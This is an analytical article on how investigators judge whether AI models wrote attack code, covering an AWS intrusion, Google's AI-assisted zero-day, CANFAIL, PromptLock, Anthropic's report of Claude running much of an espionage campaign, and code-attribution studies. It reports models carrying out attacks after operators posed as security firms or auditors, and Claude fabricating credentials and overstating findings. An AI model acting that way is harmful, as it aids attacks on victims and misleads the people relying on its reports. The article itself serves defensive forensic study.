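The attack's speed is evidence that a model wrote the script only if the script was written during the attack. The eight minutes start when the attacker took the credentials, so they exclude any earlier preparation. An attacker with a ready-made script may have had to change little more than the target user's name between versions.

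Eight minutes was not unusual either. According to Morin, Sysdig had already concluded in 2023 that the average cloud attack took ten minutes or less. Qualys' *The Sub 10 Minute Cloud Takeover* (2026) describes a ten-minute crypto-mining attack on AWS customers that Amazon observed earlier in November 2025. Much shorter intervals can rule out a person typing, but not an ordinary script. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* reports 56 requests in 141 milliseconds, about 2.5 milliseconds each, during a 16-day intrusion that it describes as AI-run.

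The Serbian comments are almost no evidence that a model wrote the code. Models often write comments in the language of the request, but a Serbian-speaking programmer would also write them without help. Brucato and Clark mainly treat the comments as a likely clue to the attacker's origin, though four short comments are hardly enough to tell Serbian from Croatian or Bosnian. The attacker also used "stevan", a common Serbian first name, in naming the rented machine's key, but the attacker could have typed any name there. The other code in the report has English comments, so the attacker may have collected scripts from more than one source.

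### Writing the scripts and making the decisions

A person can run scripts that a model wrote without the model choosing any of the steps. The table therefore has separate ratings for how strongly each sign supports the claim that a model wrote the scripts and the claim that a model chose the steps, with the strongest sign first.

| Sign | A model wrote the code | A model made decisions during the attack |
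|---|---|---|
| Missing GitHub repository | Fairly strong | None; it is in a stored file that may never have run |
| Sample account numbers | Moderate | Weak; a fixed list would produce the same requests |
| "claude-session" | Weak to moderate | Weak; a person could have typed it |
| Error handling and comments | Weak | None |
| Speed | Weak | Weak; prepared scripts are as fast |
| Serbian | Almost none | None |

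Sysdig's later publications are more cautious about attributing decisions to AI. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026 as the first agent-driven one that the company's researchers had captured, so they evidently did not count the November case. Morin calls that case "AI-assisted".

Clark argues that speed and parallel requests do not settle whether an agent composed the commands during the attack or someone wrote them beforehand, because sophisticated scripts show both. In the May case, Sysdig had recorded the commands themselves. They included a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do", and the attacker reused a password from one command's output in later commands. The attacker also queried a database table whose name seemed to be a guess, since nothing on the machine identified the application. Clark concedes that well-made human scripts can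 share some of these features, and bases the argument on the features appearing together within two minutes.

The November case has much less evidence of this kind, because AWS logs record what a caller requested but not the reasoning behind it. The attacker moved on from a user who turned out to have no administrator rights, then rented a smaller machine after five failed attempts to get a larger one, but a person could easily have made both decisions.

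The timeline gives some reason to think that a person was in charge. It lists nothing between minute 11, when the attacker created a new administrator, and minute 58. Morin writes that human decisions leave breaks in an attack, while an autonomous agent does not pause. The gap is consistent with a person reading the results or doing something else, although the timeline may omit minor requests.

### Sysdig's interest and the outside response

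Sysdig sells software for detecting attacks on cloud accounts, and its report lists the rules in its product that apply to this attack. The company also promotes a target of five seconds to detect an attack, five minutes to assess it and five minutes to respond. Sysdig's *Refreshing the 555 Benchmark for Cloud Detection and Response* (November 2026) presents an updated version of this target as an answer to AI-assisted attacks. An eight-minute break-in aided by a model is good advertising for such products. However, Sysdig published enough of the scripts and failed requests for outsiders to look for other explanations.

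No outside researcher seems to have published a test of Sysdig's conclusion. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) and Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* repeat it without question. In a statement quoted by Security Boulevard, AWS said that the attack did not affect its own services and blamed misconfigured storage buckets, but did not address whether the attacker used a model. OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes*, another of its monitor's AI-generated entries, states as fact that language models were used, where Sysdig wrote "suggest".

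### Sample account numbers as a log signal

Defenders can treat a sample account number as a warning sign without knowing whether a model wrote the code. Sysdig reconstructed the attacker's failed attempts from CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs requests. A company can set an alert for any request to take on a role in 123456789012 or another account number from Amazon's manuals. Such a request has few legitimate explanations. A developer may have run tutorial code without editing it, or the company's own coding agent may have left a sample value in place. Both are worth knowing about, because the code will not work as intended.

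The alert should check the account that a request targets rather than search the whole log for the digits, since sample numbers can also appear in descriptions and test data. The number 210987654321 looks like a sample but could belong to a real customer, so the company should check it against its suppliers' accounts before alerting on it.

A sample account number has an advantage over an internet address as a warning sign because the number in the request stays the same when the address changes. The November attacker used a tool that changed the source address with each request, and Sysdig's list has 18 addresses, 14 of them belonging to VPN services. McCarthy and Ramati counted more than 220 addresses in an attack on a single target and say that blocking addresses does very little.

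The timeline does not give a time for the attempts on the sample accounts, so it is unclear how much warning the alert would have given. If those attempts came at minute 6, along with the first failed attempts to take on administrator roles, defenders would have had about two minutes before the attacker gained administrator access. A later alert could still have limited the damage, since the attacker began running AI models at minute 58 and rented the expensive machine at minute 102.

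Nobody seems to have published how often ordinary requests refer to these accounts, but a company can count such requests in its own past logs before turning on the alert. A lack of alerts would be only weak evidence that no one has broken in, because most attackers may never use a sample number. Brucato and Clark expect such mistakes to become rarer as attackers' agents learn more about the systems they target.

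## Invented scores, addresses and credentials in other attack reports

No one has confirmed who or what wrote the scripts in the AWS intrusion. An invented or stock detail is also central to four other public cases, and in one of them the authors came forward.

| Case | Detail | Investigators' conclusion | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit found by Google, May 2026 | A made-up severity score and teaching-style comments | A model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit | None known |
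| CANFAIL malware, May 2026 | Comments that label blocks of code as unused | A model wrote filler code at the attacker's request | None known |
| PromptLock ransomware, August 2025 | A Bitcoin address linked to the currency's creator | Probably a test version | New York University researchers said it was theirs |
| Espionage campaign using Claude, September 2025 | Claimed credentials that did not work | Claude made up some of its results | Anthropic could see how the attackers used Claude, but their identity rests on its word |

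### A severity score for an undisclosed flaw

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a Python script criminals had prepared for a campaign of mass attacks. The script exploited a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not know about. The flaw let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login in a popular open-source administration tool. Google told the maker, which has since fixed the flaw.

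Google has "high confidence" that the attackers used an AI model to help find the flaw and turn it into a working exploit. Its evidence includes many explanatory docstrings (descriptions written inside Python code), a "hallucinated" severity score, detailed help menus and a tidy block of code for colouring the script's output.

The severity score is the most interesting of these signs. Databases normally publish a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, from 0 to 10, once a flaw is public. Nobody had disclosed this flaw, so it could not have had a published score. But the formula is public, so a person could have calculated one, and Google doesn't explain how it decided that a model had invented the score.

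A severity score doesn't help an attack work, but security researchers often include one when they report a flaw, and models' training data contains many such reports. The score is therefore consistent with a model imitating a researcher's report, and also with a criminal adapting a real researcher's demonstration.

The attackers' prompts may explain the style. Google describes another group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, and the operators in Anthropic's case said they worked for security firms. A model given such a prompt is likely to write up the flaw as an auditor would, with explanations and a score. Google has not published the prompts behind this exploit, so this is only a guess.

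The formatting is weaker evidence, for the same reasons as the error handling in the AWS script. Google calls it "textbook" and highly characteristic of the text that models learn from. But many hacking tools written by people also have help menus and coloured output, and Google reports no comparison with older exploits.

Google relies on the type of flaw to judge who found it, because none of these features shows that. The developer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted the rule the code was meant to enforce. Automated scanners tend to miss such mistakes because the program doesn't crash, while leading models are good at spotting them. But human reviewers find contradictions of this kind too. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* is more cautious than Google's report, saying that Google had not yet determined whether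 AI had discovered the flaw.

### Which model, and what went wrong

Google says it does not believe the attackers used Gemini. This is the easiest part of the claim to accept, because Google can see how people use Gemini. CyberScoop reports that Google is also confident the model was not Anthropic's Mythos, but does not give the reason. Notebookcheck's *Google identifies first AI-developed zero-day exploit* attributes the statement about Mythos to Google's report, but the report does not mention Mythos.

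SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the attackers' implementation probably interfered with the exploit's use, and Notebookcheck says much the same. Google's report doesn't mention any errors, and says only that Google's discovery of the exploit "may have prevented its use". Neither outlet says what the errors were, so it is unclear whether they came from the model's code or from the way the attackers planned to use it. The invented score can't have been the problem, because a docstring has no effect on what a script like this does.

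Press accounts often described the case with more certainty than Google did. SiliconANGLE called it the first confirmed case of its kind, and CyberScoop's summary said the leftovers "proved" that AI was heavily involved. Notebookcheck wrote that a model, "not a human researcher", had written the script, whereas Google wrote that a model had supported the work.

Outsiders can check little of Google's account. CyberScoop reports that Google declined to name the tool or the criminal group and did not say how it had found the exploit. Since then, no one seems to have identified the model or published a statement from the script's author. Google also has a commercial interest, since it sells threat intelligence and its report promotes its AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI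 there are "probably many more", but one case is not enough to estimate how many.

### Filler code with labels

The same report covers CANFAIL, malware that Google links to suspected Russian attackers and that targeted Ukrainian organisations. Much of its code does nothing. Attackers add such filler to make the harmful part harder to find.

CANFAIL's source code contained several comments marking particular blocks as unused. Google concludes that a model wrote the comments and that the attacker had probably asked it for large amounts of inactive code as camouflage.

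The comments are better evidence of AI authorship than neat formatting, because they defeat the purpose of the code around them. Someone who adds filler to confuse an analyst has little reason to label it, but a model asked for unused code often explains which parts are unused, as it would for any other request. The comments therefore also give some indication of what the attacker asked for. A person could have labelled the blocks as a reminder and forgotten to delete the notes, but that seems less likely when several comments survive.

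Google reached the same conclusion about a related malware family, LONGSTREAM, from different evidence. Its filler was coherent code for routine administrative tasks, and it checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. The repetition shows that the code was padding, but it is weaker evidence of who or what wrote it, since a person can paste one line 32 times and attackers were inserting junk code long before language models. The coherence of the filler is more suggestive of a language model, because coherent filler takes effort to write by hand.

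Google did not publish confirmation of authorship for either family. It states as fact that both contain filler written by a model, but uses "likely" when describing what the attackers had asked for.

Investigators can read a program's comments only when they have its source code. Converting the program into machine code normally discards comments but keeps any text the program uses while running. A Bitcoin address in PromptLock was found in such text.

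### The Bitcoin address in PromptLock

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for unlocking them. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning.

PromptLock contained prompts that it sent to a freely available language model. It then ran the scripts the model returned, which searched for files, copied them and encrypted them. ESET could tell from the prompts that a model was involved, without having to infer it from the style of the code.

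One prompt included a Bitcoin address that ESET describes in its press release as "reportedly linked to" Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. ESET's researchers wrote in a post, quoted in Security Affairs' *ESET warns of PromptLock, the first AI-driven ransomware*, that the address "appears to belong to" Nakamoto.

Only someone with an address's private key can spend the bitcoin sent to it. A criminal who directed ransoms to Nakamoto's address could not spend them, so this version of PromptLock was not ready to earn money. The samples also had an unfinished function for destroying data. ESET judged that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept (a program written to show that something is possible) or unfinished work.

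Attackers sometimes disguise destructive malware as ransomware, and those who do don't need a working payment address. The address alone therefore didn't rule out this explanation, but the unfinished destruction function counts against it for these samples.

The address was very little help in identifying who had written the program. It is public, so a student or a criminal testing an early version could have used it as a stand-in. An address linked to Nakamoto is far more common in test versions than in ransomware that criminals are using for profit, but it is probably about as common in a criminal's tests as in a university's. Nor was it a sign of machine authorship, because it appeared in the text that PromptLock sent to the model, not in the model's answer. A person probably chose it, unless someone had used a model to draft the prompt.

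According to *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, published by New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, ESET learned two days after announcing PromptLock that it was a research prototype. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and his colleagues had built it under the name Ransomware 3.0 to show that a model could carry out a complete attack for someone with no coding knowledge.

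ESET's account is slightly more cautious. ESET updated *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) on 3 September, after the researchers had contacted the company. It wrote that the researchers' prototype "closely resembles" the samples and that this supports the view that PromptLock was a proof of concept. ESET still describes the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That may be a fair description of the program, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that criminals had used PromptLock against anyone.

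### Credentials that Claude made up

In the fourth case, the attackers themselves had to deal with the invented details. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic calls Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

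The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to active attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own.

Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as critical discoveries. Anthropic says the attackers therefore had to validate every result carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

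The report gives no examples or counts of these failures. A credential that doesn't work may be real rather than invented, such as a password that the owner has changed or one that Claude found in an old file and described too confidently.

An invented password is also easier to catch than a public document presented as secret. The password fails as soon as an attacker tries it, as Amazon's sample key does in an unedited script. To discover that the document is public, someone has to recognise it or search for it. Each mistake about a document probably wasted more of the attackers' time, although Anthropic does not compare the two.

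Claude also kept files that listed the stolen credentials and the progress of each attack, which helped different operators continue the work. A false entry could have misled the next operator. Anthropic does not say whether that happened.

### Whether 80% to 90% is compatible with checking everything

The trade publication SC Media saw a tension between the high figure for autonomy and Anthropic's admission that Claude fabricated results. Two examples in Anthropic's report illustrate it. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing an attack and carrying it out, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. By these figures, people accounted for about 1% to 14% of the time.

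In a few minutes, an operator could read a summary and perhaps try a password, but could hardly validate every claim from several hours of work. Either the checking took longer than these two examples suggest, or the operators accepted some results unchecked. Anthropic's overall estimate for human effort is 10% to 20%, which leaves more room for checking than the examples do. The estimate doesn't measure how much of Claude's work was useful. If Claude spent an hour pursuing a credential it had invented, that hour would presumably still count towards its share.

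Anthropic bases the 80% to 90% figure on the operation's pace, number of requests and patterns of activity. SC Media quotes a speed of "thousands of requests per second", but according to Anthropic's full report, peak activity included thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second.

Speed alone can't distinguish a model from an ordinary script, as the AWS case showed, but Anthropic could see the use of Claude directly and did not have to infer it from traces in a victim's systems. A victim's own investigators would have seen much less. A login attempt with an invented password normally leaves the same record as any other failed login, so it would not have pointed to a model.

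Anthropic's report describes the attackers as Chinese and state-sponsored but gives no evidence for this, so outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used. It suggests that other leading models probably behave in the same way, but it did not test any.

### Attackers' own checks

Anthropic's remark that invented results are an obstacle to autonomous attacks applied to the models of 2025. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to frameworks in which several agents work together autonomously. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one such framework turned flaws into working attacks without human direction. Invented results evidently no longer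 rule out autonomous attacks, though they may still slow them down.

Google's May report suggests one reason: some attackers had begun to automate the checking. A North Korean group sent models thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and validate exploits for them. Other attackers tested agents in deliberately vulnerable environments, which Google took as a sign that they wanted more reliable results before a real attack. A suspected Chinese group used a framework that searched for weaknesses and verified them.

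PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, had a simpler safeguard. It sent Gemini a description of the phone's screen and followed the model's instructions on where to tap. The prompt included "Core Judgment Rules", which Google describes as measures against hallucination. Google does not report how well the rules worked. Written instructions did little to make models choose random numbers evenly, and rules in a prompt may be just as unreliable here. Testing each result against the target is more dependable for passwords and exploits, but it would not show that a stolen document was already public.

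## How much a leftover placeholder proves about an attack

Reports on attacks often combine three claims: that a model wrote the code, that a particular model wrote it, and that a particular person or group used the code. Each needs its own evidence. In early 2026, IBM analysed a script it named Slopoly, which kept criminals connected to a victim's server for more than a week during a ransomware attack (IBM, 2026). IBM calls the script "likely AI-generated" and says that a group it tracks as Hive0163 used it. According to CIO Dive, IBM doesn't know which AI system the group used, and infers that it was a less advanced model only from the low quality of the code.

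IBM also concludes from the script's variable names that the model was writing something malicious on purpose, so any safeguards must have failed. That conclusion depends on a model having chosen the names, which IBM calls only likely.

### Which clue bears on which claim

| Claim | More useful clues | Less useful clues |
|---|---|---|
| A model wrote the code | An address that does not exist; comments that label camouflage as unused | Neat formatting, thorough error handling |
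| A particular model wrote it | A string that one model repeats and others do not; the provider's own records | Sample values and invented names that many models share |
| A particular person or group used it | Accounts, servers and tools seen in earlier attacks | Any stock value |

A leftover placeholder is mainly evidence about whether a model wrote the code. It can help identify which model only if other models rarely produce the same value. The signing secret that GPT-5 produces most often might help, but the 104 package names invented by all five models Churilov tested can't be used to tell those models apart. Even when given a whole password, GitGuardian's program identified the right model only 55% of the time.

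Stock values are almost no help in identifying who ran the code, because a model produces the same ones for everybody. The person who ran a script may also have got it from someone else. In the AWS intrusion, the Serbian comments were a clue to the attacker's origin and the sample account numbers were a clue that a model was used, but neither clue strengthens the other.

### Working out a likelihood ratio

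Suppose, for illustration, that models write 30% of the scripts comparable to the one under investigation, and that a sample account number appears in 5% of the scripts written by models and 1% of those written by people. Of 1,000 such scripts, models wrote 300, and 15 of these contain the number. People wrote the other 700, and 7 of these contain it. Models therefore wrote 15 of the 22 scripts that contain the number, or 68%.

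The clue is five times as common in machine-written scripts, so its likelihood ratio is 5. The same calculation works with odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Before considering the placeholder, the odds that a model wrote the script are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 2.14, which is again a probability of 68%. An investigator who attributed every such script to a model would be wrong about a third of the time.

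The result depends heavily on the two starting assumptions. The table keeps the clue at 5% of machine-written scripts and changes the other numbers.

| Human-written scripts with the clue | Likelihood ratio | Models write 10% | Models write 30% | Models write 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 5 | 36% | 68% | 92% |
| 2.5% | 2 | 18% | 46% | 82% |
| 5% | 1 | 10% | 30% | 70% |

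Investigators most need the number in the first column, which is how often placeholder values occur in human-written attack code. They have not published it in the cases described so far, and the attribution studies below don't measure it either. Measuring it would take a set of attack scripts known to be written by people, ideally from before chatbots. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) compared real malicious scripts with model-written ones, and its collection of real scripts might be a place to start.

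Finding no clue is much weaker evidence than finding one. In the example, 285 of the 978 scripts without the sample number are machine-written, or 29%, compared with 30% before checking for the number.

### Clues with a common cause

Investigators usually list several signs that a script was machine-written. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if the signs are independent, both among machine-written scripts and among human-written ones.

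If the script also contains Amazon's sample access key, and this clue has a likelihood ratio of 5 on its own, multiplying the two ratios raises the probability from 30% to 91%. But Amazon's manuals contain both values, and anyone who pasted a sample program could have copied them together. If every script with the account number also had the key, whoever wrote it, the key would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 68%. If the key appeared in 60% of the machine-written scripts that had the number and 50% of the human-written ones, its additional ratio would be only 1.2, and the probability would rise to 72%.

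The same problem applies to the exploit that Google described in May 2026. Its docstrings, help menus and severity score may all have come from one source, whether a model or a real researcher's program, so they should count as roughly one clue.

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) measured this kind of overlap in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project together with a description. Ghaleb trained a program to recognise which coding agent had written each one and measured the results with F1, a score out of 1 that combines how many of the program's labels are right with how many true cases it finds. A simple rule that looked only for the agents' names scored 0.652, which fell by 0.135 to 0.517 after Ghaleb deleted the names. For a program that already used the writing style of the descriptions and messages, the names added only 0.004, so an agent's name is a strong clue but gave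 that program almost no information beyond the style.

### Controlled tests of attribution

*AgenTag* extends Ghaleb's January 2026 study, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, which tried to tell five coding agents apart using 33,580 pull requests. OpenAI Codex had written 21,793 of them, GitHub Copilot 4,967, Devin 4,822, Cursor 1,540 and Claude Code 458. Ghaleb started with 53 measurable features and removed 12 that largely repeated others. The remaining 41 covered commit messages, the layout of the description, the size and spread of the changes, the code itself and the time of submission, but none counted placeholder values.

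The best program reached an average F1 of 97.2%. The average is weighted by each agent's number of pull requests, so Codex dominates it. The unweighted average across the five agents is about 89%. When the program attributed a pull request to Claude Code, it was right 82% of the time, but it found only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and mistook most of the rest for Devin's.

The study had no human-written pull requests, so its 97.2% figure measures only how well the five agents can be told apart when one of them is known to be the author. It gives no likelihood ratio for the claim that a model was involved at all.

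Habits in commit messages mattered far more than the code. The share of messages with more than one line accounted for 44.7% of the program's decisions by one measure of importance. Ghaleb took this to mean that Codex wrote long, multi-line messages. But the August follow-up showed that Codex writes the shortest messages, and that many of the other agents' extra lines were signatures their tools add automatically. With the signatures, 55% of Copilot's messages had several lines, and without them 2% did. The January program could recognise Codex well even though Ghaleb had misread the reason, which would be a serious problem for an investigator who had to explain a finding.

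In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb removed the agents' signatures, links and names before training classifiers, and added 6,618 pull requests from human accounts. On a sample more evenly balanced across agents, classifiers scored 0.89 at identifying the agent from descriptions and commit messages together, and 0.59 from the code alone. For telling agents from people, the scores were 0.85 from the description alone and 0.65 from the code alone. Attackers seldom leave a pull request behind, so an investigator usually has only the code, the weakest of these sources.

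Classifiers can identify a model from its code alone much more accurately when every model answers the same questions. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT models solve 2,869 programming exercises in four languages, producing 91,804 programs. Their classifier identified the model with an F1 of 92.9% on programs without comments and 98.4% on programs with them. When they trained it on C, Go and Java and tested it on Python, accuracy fell to 69.7% without comments but was 93.5% with them, apparently because a model explains its code in much the same way in every language.

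In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could identify which model wrote a program, including after software had altered the code. They collected 50,000 web server programs from 20 models. The classifier picked the right model 95.8% of the time among five OpenAI models, and the paper's figures for all 20 models range from 86% to 88.5%. After a tool had shortened the names in the code, accuracy was 90% for five models and 84% for 20. The changes were automatic, so the results don't show what happens when a person rewrites the code.

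In both studies, the right answer was always on the list of candidates. An investigator can't assume this, since the author may be a person or a model that isn't on the list.

Detectors do much worse when tested on more models and more varied code. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) contains two million code samples from people and 77 models. The best detector scored 32.8 out of 100 at assigning code to a person or one of 11 model families, on a version of F1 that counts every group equally. In a separate test of telling human from machine code, mostly in unfamiliar languages or kinds of software, no detector that Orel and colleagues trained beat random guessing. Every detector wrongly flagged some of the same human-written samples, and the researchers found no consistent machine-like traits in them.

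They also tested code that a person wrote and a model then rewrote or completed, and their best detector labelled 58% of it as fully machine-written. An attacker who asks a model to tidy an old script could produce the same result, and a report that a model wrote the malware would then be misleading. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), which covers ordinary text, recommends that experts report how much a model was involved instead of a yes or no, state their error rates and never rely on a detector alone when the stakes are high.

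A detector can score high accuracy without having learned anything. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes a program that scored 88.4% accuracy on data that was 88.4% human-written. Its F1, averaged equally across groups, was 0.086, almost exactly what it would get by labelling everything human. Giving the rare groups more weight in training raised this to 0.345. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) found the opposite bias in two older detectors, which scored 50% on a balanced test by calling almost everything machine-written. A detector that gives nearly the same answer for every sample has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so its verdict provides almost no evidence of whether a machine wrote the code.

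None of these attribution tests used malware. They used programming exercises, web programs, research code and ordinary software projects, whose authors had no reason to hide.

### People leave the same traces

People also copy from documentation, and models learned their habits from what people wrote. Both make a clue more common in human-written code, which corresponds to a lower row in the table above. In the illustrative example, the probability that AI wrote the script falls from 68% to 46% if 2.5% of human-written scripts, rather than 1%, contain the sample number.

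Lines such as "Co-authored-by" are a well-known sign of coding agents, but people used them long before coding agents existed. In Ghaleb's data, 14.7% of the pull requests from human accounts contained generic lines of this kind. Ghaleb counted only markers specific to AI tools and found them in 5.0% of these pull requests. Counting the generic lines as signs of AI would have roughly tripled the estimate of hidden AI use.

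The best detector in *AICD Bench* labelled 48% of StarCoder models' output as human-written. Orel and colleagues think this is because the models learned mostly from open-source code written by people.

These objections are strongest against clues that a model copies verbatim, such as a sample key. They are weaker against mistakes that people have little reason to make, such as the missing repository in the AWS intrusion or CANFAIL's labels on its own camouflage. A single odd value can still mislead, because a person can make a strange mistake once.

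### Careful attackers and false clues

Investigators find leftovers mainly where attackers were careless, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often machine-written attack code contains them. VoidLink, a sophisticated malware framework for Linux, shows how much investigators can miss. Check Point Research (2026) concluded that a model had written almost all of it, probably under one person's direction. Before that report, most solid evidence of AI-generated malware involved inexperienced attackers or close copies of open-source tools.

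The proof came from working files that the developer had exposed by mistake. Analysts who had only the malware first judged that a team had built it over several months. In a digest for January and February, Check Point Research (2026) adds that skilled attackers leave far fewer traces in open forums, which makes it hard to measure how much they use AI.

A placeholder left through carelessness can still be valid evidence that an attacker used a model. But careful attackers are more likely to remove placeholders, so counting the cases where one remains will underestimate how many attackers use models, and may overstate the share of them who are amateurs.

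Attackers can also remove clues or plant them. Removing a clue does little harm beyond hiding a sign from investigators, since the absence of a clue was weak evidence anyway. Planting one is more harmful because it can lead them to a false conclusion. If 2% of human attackers in the illustrative example added a sample number on purpose, 21 human-written scripts would contain one alongside the 15 machine-written ones, and the probability that a script with a sample number was machine-written would drop from 68% to 42%. Tihanyi and colleagues warn that attribution systems may be vulnerable to deliberate imitation of a model's style, but they did not test this.

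Clues an attacker cannot easily reach, such as Anthropic's records of how its customers used Claude, are more reliable than a string in a script because they are much harder to fake.

### Models change

A clue that identifies a model today may not identify its successor. Ghaleb trained a program on the earliest 70% of the pull requests, which dated from December 2024 to July 2025, and tested it on the rest. Devin's F1 score was 0.71, compared with 0.88 when training and test data came from the whole period. Cursor's fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The scores for Codex and Copilot held up better, so the overall score barely changed.

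Djire proposes that detectors have a "half-life", but the test is weaker evidence of ageing than the title suggests. It used only 18 programming problems, and the seven code generators were older systems, including StarCoder and an early ChatGPT. Newer models can't explain a detector's failure on older ones. The detector may have failed because the code was unlike its training data.

Signs of poor quality are likely to disappear fastest. An IBM analyst quoted by IT Brew (2026) called the mediocrity of Slopoly "likely temporary", since models are improving and attackers are getting better at prompting them. Better models could also weaken the evidence about who is responsible. Reused code is one way to link separate attacks to one group, but CIO Dive notes that attackers may generate new malware for every attack instead of reusing code they have carefully developed.

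An investigator can reduce the problem by comparing a script with the output of models available when the attacker wrote it. Stored samples make this possible, but only for models that someone sampled.

### When ordinary software is machine-written too

Even if we knew for certain that a model wrote some code, we would learn little about whether the code is harmful. Suppose that models write 30% of attack scripts and 3% of ordinary ones. Machine authorship then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of an attack. Once models also write 30% of ordinary scripts, the ratio falls to 1 and machine authorship is no reason for suspicion.

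Models already write part of the code in ordinary projects. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) estimates that the share is higher in projects that companies maintain. It also links only 10.8% of the bugs examined from one public source, and 5.6% from another, to code that a model had probably written. These figures are approximate because they rely on a detector. At least 5% of the pull requests from human accounts in Ghaleb's data, which came from popular open-source projects, also disclosed AI help.
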